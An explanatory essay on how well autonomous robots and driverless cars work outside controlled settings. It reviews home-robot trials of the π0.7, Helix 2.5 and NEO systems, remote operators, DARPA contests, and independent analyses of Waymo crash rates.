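# Autonomous robots in uncontrolled and adversarial environments

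## What counts as a controlled, an open and an adversarial environment?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts in them without a person steering each movement. Robot vacuum cleaners, driverless taxis, warehouse carts and some missiles are all examples, but their reliability varies greatly. Much of the difference comes from where people use them, so it helps to consider a single machine in different places.

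A controlled environment is a place arranged so that the robot meets only situations its builders planned for. One example is a fenced area of a factory where a robot arm is bolted to the floor. Parts arrive at the same spot, the same way up, under the same lamps, and the arm carries them to another spot. ISHN, a trade magazine for industrial safety, calls fencing the primary means of safeguarding, and Microsoft's workplace guidance on robots lists installations that shut down if somebody removes the safeguard while the hazard is present. The fence protects people, and it also makes the engineers' job far easier because it keeps out nearly everything they did not plan for.

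A robot arm in a stranger's kitchen is in an open environment, one whose objects, people and events its builders could not list in advance. The mugs may have an unfamiliar shape, one may be behind the kettle, low afternoon sun may come through the window, and a cat may be in the room. *Robot Manipulation in Human Environments* (Edsinger, 2007) describes such places as often dynamic, hard to predict and beyond a robot engineer's control. The safety rules are also different in a home. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, notes that the main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, does not apply to service or consumer products. The latest edition of the standard's second part (ISO, 2025) is still, by its title, about industrial applications and robot cells.

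An adversarial environment is one where someone acts to make the robot fail. The third place is the same kitchen, and it might look no different from the day before, but a person in it wants the arm to fail. He might tape a printed pattern to the cupboard door, slide the mug away whenever the gripper closes, or keep his hand where the arm needs to go.

*Challenges for Robot Manipulation in Human Environments* (Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara, 2007) reported that outside controlled environments, robots had performed sophisticated manipulation only when a human operated them. In recent trials, robots have done so without an operator in unfamiliar homes. Edsinger also saw early on that open environments are not simply chaotic, because everyday objects share features that matter for using them and the people in a home can help the robot.

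### The loop inside the machine

A robot works by repeating a loop, usually many times a second. Sensors such as cameras, laser range-finders and force gauges take measurements, and software uses them to estimate the situation, for example that a mug is upright 40 centimetres ahead and the gripper is empty. The software then selects a movement that should bring the robot closer to its goal. Motors carry out the movement, which changes the scene, and the sensors measure again.

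The repetition gives the robot a chance to correct itself. If the mug slips and the camera shows it, the robot can start a new grasp on the next pass. But if the estimate is wrong and the next reading does not reveal the error, the robot will keep making the same wrong movement.

Engineers can leave out much of the estimating when a robot works behind a fence, because they know where the parts will be. A robot in a kitchen needs that estimating, and learned models have taken over more and more of its control loop. The most ambitious are vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to systems that generate control commands directly, and excludes systems that only select from a set of ready-made skills.

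Such a model learns mostly by imitation. In the usual method, as *LA4VLA* (2026) describes it, each training example contains images from the robot's cameras, the sequence of actions it took and an instruction stating the goal, and the model learns to predict the actions from the images and the instruction. RT-1, which Kawaharazuka and colleagues treat as the first model of this kind to cover a broad range of tasks, learned from 130,000 recorded episodes of 700 tasks. Its successor RT-2 added images and text from the internet, which improved its behaviour in new surroundings. The later π0 produces a whole sequence of movements at once, at up to 50 commands a second. Good demonstrations take a lot of work to collect, because people often have to steer the robot by hand, and data from the internet contains no motor commands. According to *World Action Agent* (2026), adapting a general vision-language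 model to predict actions can also weaken its understanding and reasoning.

Designers have not settled how much of the loop one network should cover. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, describe a common three-layer arrangement for humanoids, in which a large vision-language model interprets the scene and the request, a vision-language-action model issues commands, and a fast controller coordinates the body. They removed the middle layer. In a kitchen new to the system, OpenAI's GPT Astra directed a Unitree G1 humanoid by calling skills such as walking, picking up and opening drawers, and received a report on the result of each. This system is not a vision-language-action model under the stricter definition above.

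### The limits of a design

The builders of a robot arm that works inside a fence can list what it will encounter. For robots outside a fence, the nearest equivalent to that list is the operational design domain, the stated conditions (places, weather, speeds) under which a system is meant to work. For a robot lawnmower, that might be one enclosed lawn with gentle slopes and dry grass. For a driverless taxi, it is typically a set of districts, with limits on speed and weather. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the industry's standard vocabulary, defines levels from driver assistance up to "high" and "full" driving automation. A vehicle with high automation can drive itself only within its operational design domain, while one with full automation can drive itself wherever a human could drive. No company had reached full automation by late 2025.

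An operator can exclude snow or motorways from a domain of this sort by checking for them, but can hardly exclude people who mean to interfere with the car. The car has no dependable way to detect that intent in someone on the pavement.

A robot can meet unfamiliar conditions even inside its stated domain. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations on which engineers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. An arm that learned to fold white hotel towels under bright lamps faces distribution shift when somebody hands it a dark bath sheet in the evening. The robot itself can also change, even in a fenced area. *Toward next-generation learned robot manipulation*, a survey of learning methods, points out that surface friction and motor properties change over time, so a worn gripper no longer matches the one in the training data.

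Another difficulty is the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common. A kitchen floor might have spilled rice, a half-finished jigsaw or a sleeping dog on it. Suppose there are 10,000 such oddities, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of turning up during any one job. The chance that at least one turns up during a job is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5 per cent. Yet after a thousand jobs, a robot would have met only about a hundred of the oddities. The long tail therefore causes trouble even when the training data came from the same kitchens where the robot will work, because the data is finite.

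### Who is doing the work?

People sometimes do part of the work that a robot appears to do alone. A fully autonomous robot senses, decides and acts without human help. In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or approval, but the robot still controls its own movements. In teleoperation, the person controls the movements directly.

BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines remote assistance for vehicles as information or advice that a remote operator provides in response to an event, and excludes driving, fallback and urgent safety interventions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, claims that its remote assistance fits this definition. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistance agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, and that the cars request advice and can reject it. Only a US-based team that handles crashes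 and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). By contrast, Tesla's staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, as the company told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey for the report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese firms Baidu and WeRide also employ remote operators who can drive.

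Delay is one reason for remote operators to advise a car rather than steer it. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about four metres in that time. Companies told the senator's office that their average one-way delays were between 100 and 300 milliseconds.

Advice from a remote assistant can still do harm. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argued in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* that frequent calls for help are a matter of cost, and that the danger is a confused car that does not call. That seems right if the answers are good. The Markey report describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information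 from a remote assistant.

Home robots mix autonomy and remote human control even more. The US-Norwegian company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO, and its *NEO Home Robot* page offers owners a company "Expert" who will guide the robot through any chore it has not learned. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged that "much of the work will be done by teleoperators in the beginning", as DroneXL (2025) reported from an Engadget article. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which a person in a virtual-reality headset steered NEO throughout. The robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. The trial gives no evidence about NEO's software, but it suggests that the robot's hands, balance and control link are slow even when a person is in control.

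Viewers often cannot tell whether a robot in a video is acting autonomously. For *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), the website Token Runner checked ten promotional videos from robot makers. Three were labelled as showing an autonomous robot, and five gave no indication either way. The sample is small and the labels are only the makers' own claims, but the ambiguity affects any comparison between machines.

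### Chance, indifference and opposition

The cat on the worktop, glare, odd mugs and a wet floor are all natural variety. They may be awkward for a robot, but nothing selects them for that reason.

People are different because they respond to the machine. A pedestrian in a hurry may step in front of a driverless taxi because he expects it to brake. He is uncooperative, but he only wants to cross the road and would be content if the taxi handled the encounter well, whereas a saboteur would not. A workable test for borderline cases is whether the person would mind if the robot succeeded anyway. Factories have uncooperative people too. Microsoft's list of safeguards includes barriers that a person cannot deliberately defeat without tools, presumably because some workers would bypass a barrier to save a few minutes, with no wish to disrupt production.

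One of the two broad ways an opponent can act on a robot is deception, which means causing its software to hold a false estimate of its situation. The opponent can do this through the robot's sensors, for example with an adversarial patch (a printed pattern computed to make a vision model err when it appears in view) or by spoofing, which means sending a sensor a false signal that it accepts as real. The opponent can also deceive the robot with words, by giving it a false instruction or a false account of what is happening.

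Aggression means obstructing, threatening or damaging the robot, or exploiting its duty not to hurt people. A man who holds his hand in the path of a robot's arm is an aggressor even if he never touches it. Better cameras would not help, because the robot already correctly detects the hand and predicts that moving would strike it. Jamming, which drowns a radio signal in noise so that a receiver cannot pick it up, falls between aggression and deception. It is closer to obstruction because it removes information without supplying anything false, but a robot that fills the gap with a bad guess may end up deceived as well.

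### What "reliable" can mean

The most common measure in robotics research is the task success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task. The Californian company Figure, for example, claimed 56 per cent whole-task success in unfamiliar homes for its Helix 2.5 model, against 9 per cent for a comparable model without the same pretraining. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these company figures have not been independently peer reviewed. Whole-task success can be much lower than the success rate on each step. If a task has ten steps and the robot manages each with 95 per cent reliability, independently of the others, it completes the task only about 60 per cent of the time. To complete 99 per cent of tasks, it would need about 99.9 per cent reliability on every step.

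The usual measure for machines that can injure people is harm per mile or per hour. This doesn't measure how much work a machine completes, and a machine can improve on one while getting worse on the other. For example, a robot that stops whenever it is uncertain will hurt very few people but finish very little work.

The third measure, the time or distance between human interventions, is the closest to what most people mean by autonomy, but it is also the hardest to obtain. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often remote staff step in, and all seven refused to disclose it. The rate can't be worked out from staffing numbers either. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, which with 70 agents on duty round the clock comes to roughly 340 miles for each hour of an agent's time. That is consistent with one request about every six miles, if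 each takes a minute and the agents are never idle, or one in hundreds of miles, if they are idle most of the time.

Each of these numbers is an average over the situations the robot happened to meet, which limits how well it applies to other environments. A 99 per cent success rate in friendly kitchens may hold up fairly well in other friendly kitchens, but it gives no such assurance against an opponent, who can search for the situations that cause the 1 per cent of failures and recreate them.

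## How well do robots work in unfamiliar places when nobody opposes them?

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran two contests that give a baseline for robots outside controlled settings. In June 2015, at the finals of its Robotics Challenge, 23 teams sent robots through a mock disaster site to do eight tasks, including driving a small vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. Three teams finished all eight, and the fastest, from the South Korean institute KAIST, took about 44 minutes. Many of the other robots fell over, and hardly any could get up without help. The teams knew seven of the eight tasks in advance, and operators guided the robots remotely over a radio link that DARPA deliberately made unreliable.

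The final of the Subterranean Challenge, in September 2021, required more autonomy. Teams had an hour to search tunnels and caverns in Louisville, Kentucky, for 40 hidden objects such as backpacks, phones and dummies representing survivors. Rock blocks radio signals, so the walking, wheeled and flying robots had to map the site and choose their routes largely by themselves, with one human supervisor per team. The top two teams each scored 23 of 40 possible points. Robots got stuck, slipped or lost contact, but a team could lose a few and keep searching because it had brought several.

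Very little of that search required a robot to handle anything, and robots are still worse at handling objects than at moving around. Companies now sell four-legged robots that climb stairs and patrol industrial sites. Humanoids have also improved. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body controller that learned from over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion and from practice in simulation. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. In the company's demonstration, a humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions over four minutes, closing a drawer with its hip. Figure did not report error rates or the number of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*.

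Factory results are better documented. An earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW had added safety barriers and partitions for the pilot, so the environment was controlled. It is still unclear how well such skills transfer to a room that nobody has prepared.

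### How the models learn, and why they might generalise

A vision-language-action model usually starts as an ordinary vision-language model, which has already learned from internet images and text what a fridge looks like and what people keep in it. Engineers then train it further on recordings from robots. The US company Physical Intelligence published one such model, π0.7, in April 2026, and Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe in detail how it was made. Its core is Gemma3, a Google model with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", produces the movements.

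The training is still imitation, and a formula makes its goal exact. At each moment t in a recording, o stands for the recent observations (camera images and joint positions), C for the context, which in older models is just the instruction, and a for the next stretch of actions. Training adjusts the parameters θ to make this quantity as large as possible, at least approximately:

E[ log π_θ(a_{t:t+H} | o_{t−T:t}, C_t) ]

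This is the average log-probability the model assigns to the recorded movements, where T is how far back the observations go and H is how far ahead the model predicts. For π0.7, H is 50 steps, or one second on most of its robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a newer prediction, so it can react if a towel slips.

The formula rewards a model for matching the recordings, regardless of whether the towel ends up folded. A model that learns from both skilled and clumsy demonstrations therefore tends to average them. To address this, Ai and colleagues added labels to the context giving each recording's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they request quality 5 and no mistakes. To check that the labels mattered, they trained models to fold laundry, with and without labels, on the best 30 per cent of their recordings,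 the best 50, the best 80 and all of them. Models with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while the extra data could make models without labels worse.

Builders expected such models to cope with new places partly because they were pretrained on internet data. A robot that has never gripped a particular kind of ladle may still be able to identify one. Builders also hoped that the models would recombine skills. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) compares this to a language model that can translate into French and write in a given data format, and so can do both at once without having practised the combination. There is some evidence for this in robots. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks, the model got substantially worse at short tasks it had not practised. Removing a random fifth did much less damage, so the variety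 of the data mattered as well as the amount.

### π0.5 and π0.7 in new rooms

In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence called generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility or dexterity. The company trained the π0.5 model partly on recordings from about a hundred homes, then tested it in other homes, where it could tidy kitchens and bedrooms but still made mistakes.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. They ran 14 scenarios, each a sequence of three to six instructions for jobs such as tidying items away, opening furniture and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 or the intermediate π0.6. However, the score is the share of individual instructions carried out, so a robot that completes only five steps of six still scores 83 per cent, rather than the zero it would get under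 an all-or-nothing rule. Six rooms are also a small sample.

Another experiment tested π0.7 on an unfamiliar robot body. Physical Intelligence had collected its laundry recordings mostly with a small, light two-armed robot, and had none from its pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer, heavier and harder to control. π0.7 still folded T-shirts with the industrial arms, succeeding 80 per cent of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, managed 80.6 per cent by remote control on their first attempts. The model also used a different technique from the one operators often use on the small robot, where they tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. π0.7 approached the cloth from straight above, which suits the bigger arms. This seems to me the most impressive result in the paper, although the operators would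 presumably improve with practice.

New tasks went less well. The robot could often do short ones, such as wiping a pair of headphones or pressing the plunger of a coffee press, from a single instruction, but not longer ones. When told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts, did part of the job and never finished. It did much better when a person talked it through the task with commands such as "open the air fryer", but this is closer to assisted work than to autonomy because the person did the planning. But the company later trained a second model on the coaching instructions, and on five tasks that model roughly matched the human coach, without any further demonstrations of the movements.

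It is debatable how new the air-fryer task was. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer, plus material from DROID, a public collection of robot recordings, and described them as quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the DROID clip shows an arm opening an air-fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside. That is very close to putting a sweet potato inside. Ai and colleagues concede that in a dataset this large it is hard to establish which tasks are truly unseen. Whether a task is new matters for predicting what will happen with an appliance that resembles nothing in the data. It may not matter much to a household, since a robot that has practised nearly everything is as useful as one that can improvise.

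Performance also depended on how instructions were worded. π0.7 and its predecessors all succeeded on plain requests like "put the spoon to the left of the fork", but the older models fell behind on requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", which require the robot to work out which object the speaker means. Ai and colleagues also gave instructions that contradicted the training data, such as putting the rubbish in the tub for dishes and the dishes in the bin. The older models struggled with these because they tended to repeat what they had done in training, while π0.7 followed them much more often. The training recordings all showed food going from the fridge to the microwave. To get π0.7 to do the reverse, the researchers had to add a separate image model that draws what the cameras should show a few seconds later, as a target for the robot to reach.

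Ai and colleagues report that success rates across their experiments were often above 90 per cent on familiar tasks, and were 60 to 80 per cent on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar pairings of task and robot. The company ran these tests on its own model.

### Helix 2.5 in thirty homes

Figure ran a harder test in September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, as its chief executive Adcock (2026) announced, and had a humanoid attempt three chores in them. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

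Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) lists the scoring rules. To tidy a living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most a minute for each. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the four corners met to within an inch. To make a bed, it had to get the pillows and both upper corners of the duvet into the top third of the bed, with the fabric smooth. Trials earned no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person stepped in for safety. Figure fixed these rules beforehand, used one unchanged version of the model per chore, and had the trials scored blind.

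The homes and objects were new to the robot, but the chores were familiar. Figure had fine-tuned the model on recordings of tidying, folding and bed-making in other places, and checked that none of the test toys, towels or bedding appeared in them. The trials therefore provide a good deal of evidence about how well the robot does familiar chores in a new house, but they don't test whether it could do other chores.

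The comparison with 9 per cent isolates the effect of Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday things. The two models had the same design, the same robot recordings for the three chores and the same tests, but only one had first trained on Index. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* adds that both faced the same starting layouts. *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, by the Russian commentator Леви, gives the weaker model's score as 8.3 per cent rather than 9. The comparison is well designed, and I see no reason to doubt that the videos helped a great deal.

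The sixfold gap is nevertheless partly due to the scoring. Suppose that tidying succeeded as often as the three chores did on average, and that each of 14 toys was an independent chance to fail. Then an overall success rate of 56 per cent corresponds to getting each toy into the basket about 96 per cent of the time, and 9 per cent corresponds to about 84 per cent. The improvement per toy is real but much less dramatic. By the same arithmetic, a modest further gain per toy would raise the whole-task figure quickly.

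If the 420 trials were independent, they would put the true success rate between roughly 52 and 61 per cent. But there were about 14 trials per home, all with the same bed and the same awkward corners, so the uncertainty for a new home is wider. The 183 failures may also have differed greatly in how much they would matter to a family, since a duvet corner left slightly too low and a robot that somebody had to stop each count as one failure.

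Adcock posted about four hours of footage. That is about a minute per successful trial, but one tidying run in the video took about a minute and a half and folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). The video therefore probably shows only some of the trials. It does show the robot recover from missing the last object by changing its angle and trying again. It also shows a person handing the robot the basket.

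爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded as often in 30 unfamiliar homes as its predecessor, Helix 02, had at a single site where it had trained, using half as much task-specific data. If the comparison covers the same chores, the older model failed more than 40% of the time in a place it knew. The chores themselves would then be a large part of the problem, in addition to the unfamiliarity of the homes. The same outlet regretted that the comparison covered only three chores, and noted that a rented house lacks the mess of an occupied one, such as Lego on the carpet and charging cables in the sofa. Market Business News notes that Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is unsolved.

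### Tests outside the companies

Companies choose which chores to test and when to publish, so results from other groups are valuable even when the tasks are simpler. RoboArena is a network of laboratories that compare robot models on the same type of arm. An evaluator picks any task and scene, runs two models without knowing which is which, and records which did better. In 2025, its organisers reported over 600 of these paired episodes with seven models. Because evaluators choose the tasks, it is hard for developers to prepare for the test, and the blinding removes much of the bias. However, RoboArena only ranks the models, and the best of seven may still fail often. It is also not fully independent of the companies, since some of its organisers work on the π models.

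The BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by Stanford researchers, tests something closer to housework, but in simulation. The 2025 round had 50 household tasks, many of them several minutes long, and gave entrants 10,000 demonstrations to learn from. The winning team built on π0.5 and scored about 26 per cent, with partial credit. This isn't directly comparable with Figure's 56 per cent, because simulated hands and objects behave differently from real ones and the tasks are more varied. But the score is much lower despite more lenient scoring, and I suspect the breadth of the tasks explains a good part of the difference, since tuning a model for three chores is easier than covering 50.

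### Which changes do the most damage?

Success rates like these combine the effects of many differences. A new kitchen changes the light, counter height, mug position and camera angle all at once. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) separated some of these effects in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. At the University of Minnesota, they ran 2,331 trials with a real robot arm, more than 700 for each of three tabletop tasks: picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a green block inside.

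The researchers fine-tuned π0, an early model from Physical Intelligence, on demonstrations from two quarters of the table, with two table heights and two positions for the main camera. They then tested it across the whole table, with the table height and camera position each set between the two used in training. They scored each attempt by how far it got, from complete failure to finishing the task.

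Moving the object reduced performance most, moving the camera slightly less, and changing the table height least. Liao and colleagues warn that the size of each change matters. The untrained quarters of the table were about six inches from the trained ones, the new camera position was about two and a half feet from the old ones, and the new table height differed by one inch. Per inch, the object's position mattered far more than the camera's. The effect of table height was not tested much, since an inch is a small change and the model had trained at heights slightly above and below the new one.

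When two things changed together, the total loss was roughly the sum of the losses from each change alone. That is mildly good news, since the effects did not compound, but a new home changes many things at once. Oddly, the model did much worse at the lowest table than at the highest, although it had seen equally many demonstrations at each, so the amount of practice is a poor guide to where a robot will fail.

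Liao and colleagues kept the lighting constant, but they summarise earlier benchmarks, which usually found models more sensitive to camera viewpoint and to the starting positions of robot and objects than to lighting and background texture. This is plausibly because a different lamp changes the picture but not the correct movement, whereas a mug six inches to the left requires a different movement. I think people often worry about the wrong changes, because a dim kitchen looks harder to a visitor than a shifted mug does.

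Trials like these take about a minute each, and most published evaluations use fewer than 15 per task. To run fewer trials, Liao and colleagues fit a statistical model to the results so far, use it to predict the score for every untested arrangement, and next test the arrangement expected to be most informative. This typically reduced the number of trials needed by 20 to 40 out of 100, compared with picking arrangements at random.

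Their tasks were short, and for longer jobs other changes probably matter more than the camera. In the π0.7 experiments, an unfamiliar short task often worked, while an unfamiliar five-minute one failed without coaching. Unusual wording hurt the older models badly and π0.7 less. The evidence on clutter is thinner. Ai and colleagues deliberately used messy rooms where the robot could have done many different things, which tests whether it follows the instruction, but they did not vary the mess separately. For a house robot, I would rank the length and novelty of the job first, then where things are, then how the request is phrased, with lighting well below those three. The order of the first two is a guess, because none of these studies measured both on the same robot.

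### What buyers of NEO get

1X is prepared to sell its humanoid robot, NEO, at this level of reliability. According to Market Business News, the order page lists a price of $20,000 or $499 a month, a refundable $200 deposit, and first US deliveries in 2026. Other markets are to follow from 2027.

NEO is supposed to arrive with what 1X calls basic autonomy. The company's examples at launch were opening the door to guests, fetching items and switching off lights. For other chores, the owner books a session with one of the company's remote experts.

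1X's robot seems to rely on remote operators for most of its work. 爱范儿 reports that an operator has had to take over for nearly every slightly complex action, such as taking water from the fridge, loading a dishwasher or folding a jumper. The report is second-hand and appears in an article that favours Figure's approach, but it fits what 1X's chief executive has acknowledged.

1X trains a model, which it published in January 2026, on recordings from these sessions and everyday video from homes, and hopes that this will gradually reduce the need for operators. This is a sensible way to collect unusual situations, such as a customer's awkward cupboard, that a rented test house lacks. But it also lets a stranger look around the customer's kitchen during a session, so buyers need to know when an operator is connected, what the robot records and who may use the recordings.

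## What do driverless cars show about working in public?

Driverless taxis provide far more evidence than home robots like NEO. Waymo, the largest US operator, reports more than half a million trips a week. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026. The pedestrians and drivers around those cars did not volunteer for a trial. US regulators require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check some of the claims.

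### How Waymo narrows the problem

Waymo chooses where its cars drive, and it enters each of its 15 metropolitan areas slowly. In November 2025, it announced that it would map San Diego's streets, and it then tested cars there with a safety driver at the wheel. Employees were to ride without a driver before the public did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026). A spokesperson told KPBS for *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (2026) that the public service would begin with about 40 square miles and a couple of dozen cars. The company also kept passengers off freeways until November 2025, five years after it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix.

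A detailed map, made in advance, records lanes, kerbs, crossings and traffic lights, and the car finds its own position by matching what it senses against the map. The software can then focus on what the map cannot contain, such as a cyclist or a parked lorry. Waymo's cars also carry several kinds of sensor with different weaknesses. Cameras can capture signs and the colour of a light but suffer from glare, lidar measures distances with laser pulses even in the dark, and radar works through rain and measures speed directly. If a situation is still ambiguous, the car can request advice from a remote assistant.

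All this works a little like a factory fence, but other people can change a street at any time. When a road crew closes a lane, for example, the map becomes wrong within minutes.

### Crashes per mile

Crash counts for these cars are hard to compare with those for human drivers. More than half of US crashes go unreported to the police, whereas until June 2025 companies had to report almost any contact involving an automated car, including scrapes. Raw counts would therefore make the cars look much worse than they are.

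In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. They built the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, and added an estimate of unreported crashes. Of the eleven crash types they compared, collisions between vehicles at junctions showed the largest reduction, with 96 per cent fewer injury-reported crashes than for human drivers. Human Progress, which summarised the results, also lists reductions of 92 per cent for crashes with pedestrians, 82 per cent for cyclists and 93 per cent for crashes involving only one vehicle. *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the paper after peer review, but Waymo had an obvious interest in a favourable result.

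Insurance claims avoid the reporting problem, because people who want compensation have a reason to come forward. A study of 25.3 million miles, which Waymo published with the insurer Swiss Re, counted third-party liability claims, meaning claims by other people against the car's operator. There were nine for property damage and two for injury. Jang reports that these were 88 and 92 per cent below the rates for human-driven vehicles in the same areas, and almost as far below those for recent models with driver-assistance features. By the first set of percentages, human drivers would have produced about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 70 to 99 per cent.

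The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US motor insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' written accounts of 736 crashes between July 2021 and December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no costly sensors or famous name. Only 22 per cent met that test, even counting the doubtful cases. For comparison, they used police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways because driverless Waymo cars did not use them at the time.

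| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

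Allowing for chance, the overall reduction is between 60 and 75 per cent. Waymo's mix of cities does not explain this. If human drivers had covered Waymo's miles in each area at their usual crash rates, they would have had about 192 crashes, compared with Waymo's 64, which is still a 67 per cent reduction. Crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less common. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate we would expect only about one over 50 million miles, so this is little evidence of a lower fatal crash rate.

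The comparison depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. In the IIHS data, human drivers crash about twice as often per mile in Phoenix as in San Francisco. But on Waymo's safety page, which compares crashes causing serious injury or worse, the human rate is about four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Part of the reason is that Arizona requires police reports for damage above $300, while California's threshold is $1,000. Teoh and colleagues also had to use a San Francisco region that includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. If dense city streets produce more crashes per mile, the 35 per cent figure understates Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

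Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have no passengers to hurt. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the table's crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the more severe crashes of driverless cars with those of human drivers, and found that 28 per cent of the driverless cars' crashes caused an injury, against 66 per cent of the human drivers'. Among driverless cars with someone inside, the figure was 44 per cent, so empty cars explained about two fifths of the gap.

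Empty miles also weaken the case for robotaxis as a way to make a city safer. Hatlestad (2026), a climate campaigner, notes in the opinion piece *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months carried no passenger. If that share held for the IIHS sample, Waymo's crash rate per mile with a passenger would be about 37 per cent below the human rate per mile driven, rather than 68 per cent. This comparison is too harsh on Waymo for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human taxi, because human taxis also drive empty between fares. It is fairer for someone who would otherwise have driven her own car.

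*Where ADS Crashes Differ* also uses a method that needs no mileage data. Jang compared the mix of crash types in 828 incidents from all US operators with the mix in a national sample of police-reported crashes, using a language model to classify the companies' accounts. The share of crashes involving a turn across oncoming traffic was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and single-vehicle crashes also made up a much smaller share. In rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, whereas for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

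This mix of crash types cannot show how often the cars crash, but it is consistent with the reductions that Waymo's researchers reported. One weakness of the method is that it relies on the companies' wording. The language model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of the 26 crashes where the recorded point of contact showed that it was, so Jang based the rear-end result on the contact records. The evidence on cyclists is also weaker than Waymo's percentages suggest. Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate with cyclists slightly above the human rate, but they had only three crashes to work from, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human one.

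Waymo's newer figures cover 170.7 million miles to the end of 2025. The company now claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). Independent studies do not yet cover this many miles, but an analysis of federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. Its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year because it had many more cars on the road.

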